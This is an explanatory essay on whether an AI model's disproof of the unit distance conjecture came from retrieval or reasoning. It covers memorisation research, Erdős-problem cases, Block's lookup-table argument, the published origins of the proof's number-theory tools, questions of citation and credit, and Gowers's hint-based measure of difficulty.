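Liu and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and gave each one the first 25 tokens of every document. One of the larger models, with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), produced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to about 40% of them. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage,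 the figure fell to about 1%.

Liu and colleagues searched the remaining data for text resembling a random few of these passages and each time found near-copies that the filter had missed, so the new models hadn't invented the passages independently. After the strictest filtering, the passages that remained were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of what they called creative generalisation in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by 2026 standards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another small model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

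Liu and colleagues also took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each text and briefly trained existing models on them. When about half the tokens in every copy were replaced with random ones, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters still learned to reproduce the original post word for word. A model can therefore recall a text that a search for matching phrases would not find in its training data.

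A third definition asks what difference a document made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, an early study with small models, defined the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x),

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Unusual documents, such as news reports in capital letters, scored as high as 0.65. Near-identical reports about stock options scored about 0.04, because a model that missed one of them had usually seen others like it.

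### Why these measures suit proofs badly

None of the three measures would settle where a proof came from. A mathematician can change all the notation in a proof and reorder its lemmas without changing the idea, so a model could retrieve an argument without extracting any text. A phrase such as "let K be a totally real number field" occurs in many unrelated papers, so an n-gram test with a small n would match parts of almost any proof to the training data. With a large n, the test would miss a reworded copy.

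Counterfactual memorisation comes closer to the right question, which is whether the model would still have found the proof if a particular paper had been missing from its training data. But a document's score is low when many others contain the same material, so a model could know the Golod-Shafarevich theorem even though no single textbook made much difference. Applying the idea to a proof would mean removing every statement of the relevant result from the training data, retraining the model and seeing whether it still solved the problem. For a leading model this would be extremely expensive, and only the company that trained it could try.

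An influence function estimates how much the probability of a given answer would change if a document had been missing from training, without the computation needed to retrain the model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

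If a model retrieves an answer, a few documents containing that answer should influence it strongly. If it applies a general method, many documents should each have a little influence, and the same ones should influence its answers to different questions of the same kind. The factual questions looked more like retrieval. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of them in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Those influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, for example with a formula or computer code for the slope of a line. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others.

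This is decent evidence that even older models did more than look up answers to math questions. But the questions covered only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and putting new numbers into a known procedure takes much less than finding a new proof. Ruis and colleagues also had access to the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI has for the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

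### Erdős problems that already had answers

In October 2025, OpenAI staff publicly mistook retrieval for discovery. Mark Sellke, who later helped verify the unit distance proof, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, called Weil's announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

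According to The Decoder, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had done a literature search, which was useful because it found papers Bloom had missed.

Problem 281 is a harder case. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed this number theory question in 1980, and Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro a few months after the incident with GPT-5. Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Soon afterwards, a contributor to Bloom's site noticed that Erdős had unknowingly proved the main part of the answer in a result he published with Harold Davenport in 1936. An obscure theorem by Rogers immediately reduces the problem to that result.

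So the theorem wasn't really new, but the proof was, and Tao considered it "rather different" from the one in the literature. That difference is some evidence that the model didn't simply reword the older solution, although earlier proofs could still have influenced it in some other way. If the model did work the argument out, it reasoned its way to a result that people could already have deduced from the literature.

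It is much less clear that the AI systems did anything original with problem 397. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle later found the same one together. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had checked Aletheia's logs and concluded that it hadn't taken the solution directly from the literature. They accept that it could still have absorbed the idea in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". The agreement between the systems doesn't do much to show originality, because they may have learned from the same source, or the counterexample may just be the natural one to try.

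The same team found that searching for earlier solutions was harder than checking the mathematics. At one point they believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems were new, but on closer investigation they found that only five were. A remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, though its authors seemed unaware of the connection. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had also found some of the remaining solutions but thought them too minor to publish. Other cases look more original. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one in which GPT-5.4 Pro, after a single prompt, seems to have used a method new to problems of that kind.

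The unit distance conjecture was far better known than most of these problems. A solution to a minor question can go unnoticed in a journal for decades, but a published counterexample to this conjecture would have attracted attention at once. The model is therefore very unlikely to have retrieved the whole proof from published work, though it could have retrieved most of the parts.

### Block's lookup table

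Suppose that a proof is correct and that the program which produced it answers every further question sensibly. It might seem pedantic to ask whether the program was reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that the question still matters. His argument concerns intelligence in conversation, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, and goes as follows:

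1. Suppose that intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Then anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. In principle, a team of programmers could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine could then answer every remark by finding a conversation on the list that began in the same way and typing its next line.
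3. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly, but it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking.
4. So the capacity isn't enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the thing that produces it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Block supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his ability, because the grandmasters are really playing each other.

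An obvious objection to the second premise is that the list would be too long. Block himself considered an estimate of 10^1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates that such a machine could sustain a conversation for about 27 seconds, even if it stored information as densely as one could imagine and retrieved it at the speed of light. Block answered this kind of objection by saying that he needed the machine to be logically possible, not practical.

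For proofs, though, the size of the table is hardly an obstacle. A table needs only one entry to "solve" the unit distance problem, and a phone could store solutions to all 1,179 problems that were on Bloom's site in early 2026.

A better reply in this case is that Block's programmers have to think of every response beforehand, and no one could have put a disproof of the conjecture in a table if no one had one before May 2026. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point with multiplication. A system that knows how to multiply can work out 13 × 12, which is missing from a table that stops at 12 × 12.

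The same work describes an older experiment in which researchers tested this by training a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested it on games from the whole tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal, about the same as for a model trained without the gap. A table of games from the training data would have lacked entries for many of those positions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis about language models, to be accepted unless the evidence rules it out. They think the evidence does rule it out, because models can blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce something new.

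The reply works against a table of complete proofs, provided that the training data contained no unpublished disproof. It is much weaker against a table of fragments. A system that retrieves a familiar technique for each familiar kind of difficulty might assemble a proof that nobody had stored, and it isn't obvious whether to call this lookup or reasoning. One way to find out is to change the problem so that the familiar technique fails, and test whether the system detects the failure.

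The reply also doesn't show that a new answer must come from reasoning. Block remarks in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident. No programmer would have thought of the answers beforehand, but the machine would still only be looking them up. A less fanciful example is a program that lists every possible formal proof in order of length until a checker accepts one as a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Given enough time, the program would succeed without any understanding of distance.

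### Novelty and reasoning

Comparing a proof with earlier work can show whether it is new, but not whether the model found it by reasoning. That requires evidence about how the model worked, such as its chain of thought, its training data, its failed attempts or its performance on altered versions of the problem.

Evidence that a proof is new isn't automatically evidence that the model reasoned. Novelty counts against the model having retrieved the whole proof, but it doesn't show whether the model used guided inference or a lucky search, or how it chose the results it combined. Reasoning can also produce an old result. A model that had never seen Pythagoras's theorem and worked out a proof from the axioms would be reasoning, even though the theorem is more than 2,000 years old.

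## Which parts of the proof were already in print

Most of the tools in the model's proof were years or decades old. In the companion paper, Alon and colleagues attribute the crucial ideas to three groups of number theorists, none of whom had been writing about unit distances.

The proof generalises Erdős's grid from 1946. In *The Unit Distance Problem*, the programmer Bram Cohen finds it plausible that the model took direct inspiration from that construction, which one can read as algebra projected onto the plane. The edited working that OpenAI published, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, supports him. It opens with Erdős's count of unit distances, and the model keeps returning to that count as the benchmark for other constructions.

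### Infinite towers

The counterexample needs a number field whose class field tower never ends, and Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such fields exist. Number theorists at the time wanted to know whether they could always restore unique factorisation by enlarging a number field enough. They can do so only if the field's class field tower ends, so the theorem showed that the answer is no.

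Infinite towers proved useful in engineering problems. In 1986 Hendrik Lenstra used them to build error-correcting codes, which are lists of strings that differ in enough places for a receiver to repair a few mistakes. A year later Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used lattices from the same kind of tower to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. A bounded root discriminant helps here for the same reason as in the unit distance proof.

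Alon and colleagues point out that codes and sphere packings are already high-dimensional problems, so a high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try, but the unit distance problem is about the plane. A packing also needs only points that are far apart, while the counterexample needs exponentially many lattice vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. The counterexample then projects the lattice onto the plane, which would ruin a packing because points that were far apart can end up very close together.

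Number theorists had applied fields of growing degree to a problem of fixed dimension at least once before. In 2012 Mikhail Belolipetsky and Alexander Lubotzky used class field towers, which supply such fields, to count lattices inside a fixed Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Their problem had nothing to do with distances between points.

The proof also needs chosen primes to split completely all the way up the tower. Hajir and Maire described a method for this in 2001. With Ramakrishna, they went much further in *Cutting towers of number fields* (2021), building infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split. Every split prime adds a relation to the tower's Galois group, and too many relations can make the group finite. But in a refined version of the Golod-Shafarevich theorem, a relation counts for less if it only affects layers high up in the tower, so one can keep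 adding primes as long as their relations take effect higher and higher up.

In its paper, OpenAI describes the tower as a special case of Hajir and Maire's method. The proof needs only finitely many primes to split and uses relations at one fixed depth, so the literature already contained a stronger result than the proof required.

### Numbers of absolute value 1

The proof's method for producing arrows resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007, based on an idea they shared with Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They wanted to limit how many ideal classes become trivial when raised to a fixed whole-number power ℓ. They took small primes that split and raised their prime factors to the power ℓ. If there were too many such classes, two of these powers would fall into the same class, by the pigeonhole principle. Their ratio would then give a number with small absolute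 values and a small denominator. A number that simple can't generate a field with a large discriminant, so there can't be too many such classes.

The unit distance proof also sorts products of split primes into classes and takes ratios. But Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number, and its exact size mattered. The counterexample needs exponentially many numbers as the degree grows, and their common denominator can be very large as long as it stays the same throughout the tower.

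Other number theorists had counted elements of absolute value 1 in CM fields. Alon and colleagues cite work by Victor Batyrev and Yuri Tschinkel from 1998 and by Shabnam Akhtari, Jeffrey Vaaler and Martin Widmer from 2025. These counts fix the field and allow increasingly complicated numbers. The model instead fixed the denominator and enlarged the field.

For example, 100, which is 4D² with D = 5, can be written as a sum of two squares of ordinary whole numbers in 12 ways, counting signs and order: 4 from 10² + 0² and 8 from 6² + 8². In any fixed totally real field, the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares grows more slowly than any power of D. But according to the companion paper, the new argument implies that for some fixed D, the number of ways grows exponentially with the degree of the field in an infinite tower of fields.

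### What nobody seems to have written down

No earlier work found so far builds planar point sets with many unit distances by letting the degree of a number field go to infinity. Alon and colleagues call the growing degree "a novel ingredient", but describe the general idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields as "not altogether new". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine coauthors, had briefly tried that idea with fields of bounded degree, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, without success.

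Even the use of fields of growing degree is new only in this application. Victor Wang mentions several areas of number theory where sequences of objects of increasing degree have been decisive. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, notes that number theorists often fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits, instead of fixing a field and counting primes. In his view, half of the model's change of perspective is therefore familiar. The other half, using a tower of fields of unbounded degree, is much rarer in problems of fixed dimension.

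Combinatorialists had no name for the technique until after the disproof. According to a post on Tao's blog, What's new, Cosmin Pohoata proposed the names "horizontal amplification" for adding more primes, as Erdős did, and "vertical amplification" for raising the degree. The lack of an earlier name is weak evidence that the technique was new to people in the field, since a few of them could have tried it without naming it.

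Nobody appears to have reported a precedent by December 2026. Leading experts have looked at the proof's origins, and anyone who had published the idea earlier would have had good reason to say so. But nobody has described a systematic search. The nine mathematicians had at most about two weeks, judging by Scientific American's date for the successful query, and they were also checking and simplifying the proof during that time. Tao was trying to explain the constructions with as little number theory as possible, not to establish priority.

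It's very unlikely that everyone missed a complete earlier disproof, but a hint would be much easier to miss. Somebody could have written "try fields of growing degree" in lecture notes, a thesis or a forum post without checking whether it worked, and a search of journal articles wouldn't find it. People do overlook such remarks, as Feng and colleagues found with Erdős problem 1089. Only OpenAI can search the model's training data for a similar remark about unit distances.

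### The argument from known ingredients

A column from the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, takes it for granted that a language model was working with ideas mathematicians had already explored and written about. A sceptic could turn this into an argument that the model retrieved its proof:

1. Every ingredient of the proof was already in print.
2. If every ingredient of a proof is in print, putting them together adds nothing of substance.
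3. If a model adds nothing of substance to what is in print, it has retrieved its proof.
4. So the model retrieved this proof.

Nearly all the theorems and standard techniques in the proof were already in print. The fields, the towers, the splitting and the pigeonhole step all have published precedents. It is less clear whether the geometry does. Alon and colleagues call their two main lemmas "the key novelty", though they trace one of them to an idea of Ellenberg and Venkatesh. As far as anyone knows, nobody had published the idea of applying all this to points in the plane.

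Many human proofs contradict the claim that the sceptic's argument depends on most, that combining known ingredients adds nothing. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to two of them, by Hao Huang and Zeev Dvir, and nobody thinks that either man looked up his proof. Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science that had been open for about thirty years. He had to show that if you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. He wrote the cube's network of edges as a table of 0s and 1s, then changed some of the 1s to −1s so that the table, multiplied by itself, gave n times the identity matrix. The result then follows from a nineteenth-century theorem about eigenvalues that many undergraduates learn. Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture mainly uses elementary facts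 about polynomials.

A more recent case uses some of the same number theory as the model's proof. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and AA the set of all products of two members. The numbers from 1 to n have few different sums but many products, and the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Erdős conjectured that at least one of the two sets must have close to |A|² members, where |A| is the number of members of A. In late May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues disproved this for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*.

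Bloom and colleagues started from an example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every term of a short geometric progression by every number in an interval. This reduces both counts, but only by a logarithmic factor, because the terms of a geometric progression spread out quickly. Bloom and colleagues replaced the progression with units, which are integers of a number field whose reciprocals are also integers of that field. In a totally real field of degree d, the units extend in d − 1 independent directions, so there are far more of them below a given size. They also replaced the interval with a d-dimensional box of the field's integers. The saving and the size of A both grow exponentially with d, so both counts are at most |A|^(2−c) for a fixed c above zero. They sketch a calculation that gives c = 0.00000087.

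Nearly all the number theory in this disproof is in ordinary textbooks. The exception is a 1978 theorem by Jacques Martinet, which supplies totally real fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminants. If the sceptic's argument worked, these four mathematicians would have retrieved their result too. They even had an advantage the model lacked, because OpenAI's counterexample had just put the idea of growing degree into print, and they credit it with inspiring them to revisit the problem. GPT-5.5 Pro served as a sounding board early on and suggested one lemma, so the proof isn't purely human. But the mathematicians had all the main ideas, and it would be odd to call their work retrieval.

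The sceptic could reply that "ingredient" should also include the insight that the pieces belong together. It is then plausible that a proof with only published ingredients adds nothing, but the claim that every ingredient was in print is no longer supported, because nobody has found that insight in print. The argument seems strong only if it uses "ingredient" in two different senses.

Adding nothing of substance is also different from retrieving a proof, which requires an existing argument to copy. If the pieces were in print but the whole proof was not, the model recombined them, however easy or hard that was. The MAA column doesn't conclude that the model retrieved its proof either. Its author credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and putting in the effort to apply known approaches, and adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

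This also resolves an apparent disagreement about originality. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the model had invented no new mathematics, while Shankar wrote in the companion paper that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Bubeck is right about the tools, since the model introduced no new kind of number field and no new theory of towers. Shankar was talking about the choice to fix the primes, vary the field and use a tower, which can be original even though the tools are old. He calls the result a generalisation of Erdős's own proof. OpenAI blurred this distinction in its announcement by using the heading "New techniques from algebraic number theory". The techniques were new to the unit distance problem, but number theorists had known them for years.

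### Who should get the credit

In its final answer, the model named several older results, including Golod and Shafarevich's argument and Shafarevich's bound on relations, but cited no papers. OpenAI's staff added references when they rewrote the proof. Their published list has 30 entries, including the 2001 and 2021 papers on towers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. It leaves out Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Lenstra, and Litsyn and Tsfasman.

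Leaving out the papers on codes and packings is fairly easy to defend, since the proof doesn't use their results. Leaving out Ellenberg and Venkatesh is harder to defend because the pigeonhole step is so close to theirs, although the step is short enough that a number theorist might well rediscover it.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another author of the companion paper, objects that the model's paper didn't properly reference closely related ideas. She points out that when human authors fail to cite earlier work, other mathematicians assume they didn't know about it and had the idea independently, because the profession expects people to cite whatever influenced them. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work". The missing references therefore aren't evidence that the model came up with the pigeonhole step itself or that it copied the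 step, since a model can leave out a reference for many reasons.

Wang raises a problem that better citations wouldn't solve. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result that might be worth a lot of money. He also asks whether mathematicians who put their work online for anyone to read mean to include AI. His first question assumes that the model drew on the three mathematicians' papers, which he thinks its chain of thought "likely indicates", but it could have learned the method from one of the many other works that use it. Which work it learned from matters for deciding whom to thank, but much less for Wang's point about consent, because the source was somebody's freely available work either way.

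Later papers have filled some of the gaps in the references. Sawin cites Ellenberg and Venkatesh as well as Lenstra's codes. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (June 2026) and *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (July 2026) both cite *Cutting towers of number fields*.

Wood expects many papers to contain ideas that an AI suggested, and she wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite those ideas. The sum-product paper already shows why this is difficult. Bloom and colleagues needed to know that a unit other than 1 and −1 can't be close to 1 in absolute value in every embedding at once. They relied on a theorem by Andrzej Schinzel until GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a proof a few lines long. If such a unit u were close to 1 in absolute value in every embedding, then u² + 1/u² − 2 would be a nonzero integer of the field whose value in every embedding lies between 0 and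 1. The product of these values would then be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible. Bloom and colleagues credit the model by name for this lemma, but they can't know whether it had learned the trick from somebody who should also be credited.

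## How large the remaining step was

Most of the tools were already in print. The remaining step was to see that they applied to points in the plane and to make them work together. The mathematicians who studied the proof disagree about how hard that was. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right experts could have done it in about the time they spent reading the proof. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried something similar, finds the construction intimidating even for people who know how it works.

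### Why larger number fields looked useless

Erdős kept to the Gaussian integers and took larger and larger ones. The obvious generalisation is to do the same with the integers of another CM field. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains that this would have discouraged anyone who tried it, because every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again.

A CM field K contains a totally real field F of half its degree. (For the Gaussian integers, F is the rationals.) Whenever a prime ideal of F splits into two conjugate factors in K, we can choose either factor, so k of these ideals give 2^k choices. Each point then has 2^k neighbours, apart from an effect of the class number. Every ideal has a norm, a whole number that measures its size and equals p for an ordinary prime p. More choices require more points, because the number of points n has to be roughly the product of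 the norms of the k ideals.

Ideals with small norms need the fewest points, so suppose we take every suitable one with norm up to some limit X. Their number hardly depends on the field, because every number field has about X/log X prime ideals of norm up to X, just as with ordinary primes, and about half of these ideals split in K. Most of their norms are close to X on a logarithmic scale, so n is about X^k and each point has about 2^k = n^(log 2/log X) neighbours. Since log X is about log log n, this gives Erdős's bound whatever the degree of the field.

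For example, 11 primes below 100 split in the Gaussian integers, from 5 and 13 up to 97. The field of degree 4 that contains i and √3 has 12 suitable ideals with norm below 100. The primes 13, 37, 61, 73 and 97 supply two each, but 5 and 7 supply only one each, with norms 25 and 49. The prime 17 supplies none, because the norm there is 17² = 289. By this rough count, each point has about n^0.195 neighbours with the Gaussian integers and n^0.183 with the larger field, so using the larger field does not improve the result.

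Sawin also asks whether a finer comparison might have favoured some fields over others. The count of prime ideals has an error term of order √X, which matters more than the class number when X is large. This error term oscillates, so which field does better depends on X. Someone comparing fields this way would have had no reason to try a sequence of them.

Small experiments would have been discouraging too. Understanding AI built an arrangement of 1,345 points with a method similar to the model's and found 5,916 unit distances. A square grid with slightly fewer points, 1,296, has 7,632. The new construction beats the grid only when the number of points is enormous.

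OpenAI's model kept the size of the region and the primes fixed and let the degree grow. According to a rough calculation in What's new, Terence Tao's blog, the degree has to grow faster than any power of the number of primes before the bound changes its form. If it grew only like the fifth power, the bound would still be n^(1+C/log log n), with C at best about six times as large as before.

Tao imagines an "alternate timeline" in which someone first found the construction that uses many square roots, as a fairly natural modification of Erdős's, and later improved it with class field towers. That would have divided the step into two smaller ones. But people found the intermediate construction only after the disproof, with the help of another AI model, so it's hard to know whether it would have seemed natural beforehand.

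Combinatorialists also had a familiar reason to consider high dimensions. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, compares the proof to the "tensor power trick", which turns one small success into arbitrarily large ones. He starts with the set A = {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Adding pairs of its members gives 26 different numbers, while subtracting them gives only 25. The same method works for larger sets made of lists of d members of A, added and subtracted one entry at a time. These lists have 26^d distinct sums and 25^d distinct differences, so for every d, the number of sums is the number of differences raised to the power 1.012.

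The unit distance proof is similar in structure. It gains a constant advantage in each dimension and lets the number of dimensions tend to infinity. Bloom points out that this trick is easy to use for sums and differences because the sets can be in any number of dimensions. Points in the plane have only two coordinates, so the model needed number fields to supply more dimensions and a projection to return to the plane. Someone who knew the trick would have had a reason to increase the dimension, but would still have had to find a way to do it.

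### Who could have found it

Of the known attempts, Tsimerman's came closest. He looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree, but according to Tao's analysis, such fields can only reproduce Erdős's bound.

He did think of letting the degree grow, but he writes in the Alon and colleagues paper that this is "a very scary dynamic" and often doesn't work out. One has to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region of the lattice to take, whether to multiply many primes together and how much splitting to require. These choices affect one another. More splitting, for instance, gives more arrows but makes suitable fields harder to construct. Scientific American suggested that even the few people looking for a counterexample were unlikely to persist with something so tedious without "any enticing hint of success", and Sawin's calculation shows why they wouldn't have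 seen one.

At least one mathematician had also thought of using fields of growing degree, but he reasonably chose to work on something else. The model's achievement was to carry the idea through to a disproof.

Thomas Bloom makes a broader argument in the companion paper about why people missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. They spent a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture.
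2. They seriously tried to disprove it, although Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it.
3. They thought it worth putting significant time into extending the original construction to other number fields.
4. They knew enough class field theory to recognise that existing results could supply the infinite tower of fields they needed.

Tsimerman looked for a counterexample in number fields, but only briefly. Most combinatorialists who spent longer on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture, and many of them wouldn't have known the relevant number theory. Several of the number theorists on the companion paper had hardly thought about the problem before they saw the solution. Arul Shankar and Wood had never encountered it.

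Bloom thinks the AI met all four conditions, and credits its patience and its familiarity with a huge range of technical tools. But it had some help with the first two. The prompt specified the problem and called for a proof or a disproof, so nobody had to persuade the model that a disproof was worth attempting. The model also had no career or other work to weigh against the time it spent on number fields.

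This is a convincing explanation of why the problem stayed open, but it is weaker evidence about how the model solved it. Most of the conditions concern what someone chooses to spend time on, and a system with enough test-time compute could try an approach without first judging it promising. Recognising that class field towers would help looks much more like inference guided by the problem. Textbooks on towers don't mention unit distances, so the model had to turn a question about points in the plane into one about root discriminants and split primes before it could use results about towers.

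Daniel Litt, another coauthor, gives two reasons why a well-known problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone has missed. People may have settled on a poor approach or a false belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them don't know. Both apply here. He suspects that such problems have been rare, but expects people to find quite a few more.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

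Timothy Gowers tries to describe the size of the step more precisely with an informal measure, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", which he has discussed with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Gowers's version is the length of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct a proof. The length is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

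Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof once they have them. He doesn't use hint length alone because an expert without the hints can try all 2^k possible sequences, so a short hint saves little work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would need 1,000 hours to find a proof with no hints, and that dismissing a wrong hint takes one hour:

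| Length of hints in bits (k) | Possible hints (2^k) | Hours to finish (t) | 2^k + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 8 | 200 | 208 |
| 6 | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 1,029 |

If these are the only options, six bits of hints give the lowest total, 104. Ten bits make the proof almost trivial to finish, but there are so many possible ten-bit hints that searching them takes longer than finding the proof unaided.

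Gowers then imagines the hints for the unit distance disproof as parts of an exam question:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Take the best known construction and generalise it. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, so this naturally leads an expert to other number fields.
- Try number fields of increasing degree, but use prime ideals of bounded norm.

The last hint came from Sawin, whom Gowers had asked for help with the number theory. Sawin thought the hint would help an expert make substantial progress but probably wouldn't reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers didn't think ideas already in the literature would add much to the total, because an expert might already know them or only need to be told to look something up.

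To count the bits, Gowers imagines a book of hints in which common pieces of advice have short codes. "Look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" could be the only two one-bit entries. He doesn't put a number on the other hints, but if generalising the known construction took 5 bits and changing the degree took 8, the total would be 14 bits, including the one for "look for a counterexample". There would be 2^14 = 16,384 possible hints of that length, and each further bit would double this number.

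Surprising hints deserve more weight. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Being told to look for a counterexample would therefore have changed his view far more than one bit suggests. The standard measure in information theory gives a message of probability p a weight of log₂(1/p) bits. The hint would thus give one bit to an expert who thought there was a 50% chance that the conjecture was false, and about 4.3 bits to one who put the chance at 5%. In the invented example, counting the hint as 4.3 bits instead of one would multiply the number of hints to search by ten, to about 164,000.

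This adjustment also means the same proof can be harder for people than for a model. A mathematician who trusted Erdős had to overcome a strong expectation that the conjecture was true before trying to disprove it. The model had presumably learned the same expectation from the literature, but its prompt treated proof and disproof equally, so the expectation may have been less of an obstacle.

Gowers concludes that the total length is fairly short, even allowing for surprise. He guesses that experts would have needed quite a bit more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of different distances, because it used several surprising ideas whose connection to the problem wasn't obvious. He says he is "speculating wildly", and he doesn't write out the hints for that proof, so this comparison is little more than an informed impression.

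The measure has other weaknesses, most of which Gowers admits. Adding 2^k and t ignores the time needed to explore the possible hints. If it took the full 40 hours to discover that a six-bit hint was wrong, trying all 64 could take 2,560 hours, which is worse than having no hints. The length also depends on which experts one has in mind, how motivated they are, and what counts as an exercise. Gowers thinks one could refine the measure to fix some of these problems, but he doesn't claim to have done so.

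A mathematician advised only to look for a counterexample and generalise Erdős's construction would probably have tried a fixed number field, which by Sawin's calculation gives Erdős's bound again. The missing hint, to raise the degree while keeping the primes small, fits in a sentence. But people usually search by following signs of progress, and getting the same bound would have given them no sign that they were close to a breakthrough.

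A short list of hints also makes it more plausible that the system found its direction by search. A system that could competently follow up each of several thousand generic suggestions might eventually reach the right one without any special insight into the problem. Following up each suggestion would take a lot of mathematics, unlike a blind search through words, which can't produce a long proof. But the choice of direction would then be less impressive than the work that came after it.

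### GPT-5.5 with a small hint

One way to test Gowers's idea is to give a model a hint and see whether it can finish the proof. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, did something like this soon after OpenAI's announcement. Ma found that GPT-5.5, a model the public could already use, could disprove the conjecture "if given a small hint".

The report is a single sentence that doesn't include the wording of the hint, the number of attempts or the name of anyone who checked the proof. If Ma only told GPT-5.5 to look for a counterexample, the model found nearly all of the argument itself, but if the hint mentioned number fields of growing degree, Ma had supplied the part that experts found hardest to see. One success in two attempts would also be much stronger evidence of the model's ability than one in two hundred. It also matters whether the model could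 search the web, because the proof was already public.

Understanding AI asks what else people could discover with existing models if one of them could disprove this famous conjecture without anyone noticing. This is a reasonable question, but before May nobody knew what hint to give. People who already have a solution can choose a hint that works, but on an open problem they have to try many that don't. An experiment with hints would be much more informative if it also included misleading ones, to show whether the model abandons a bad suggestion or writes a plausible false proof.

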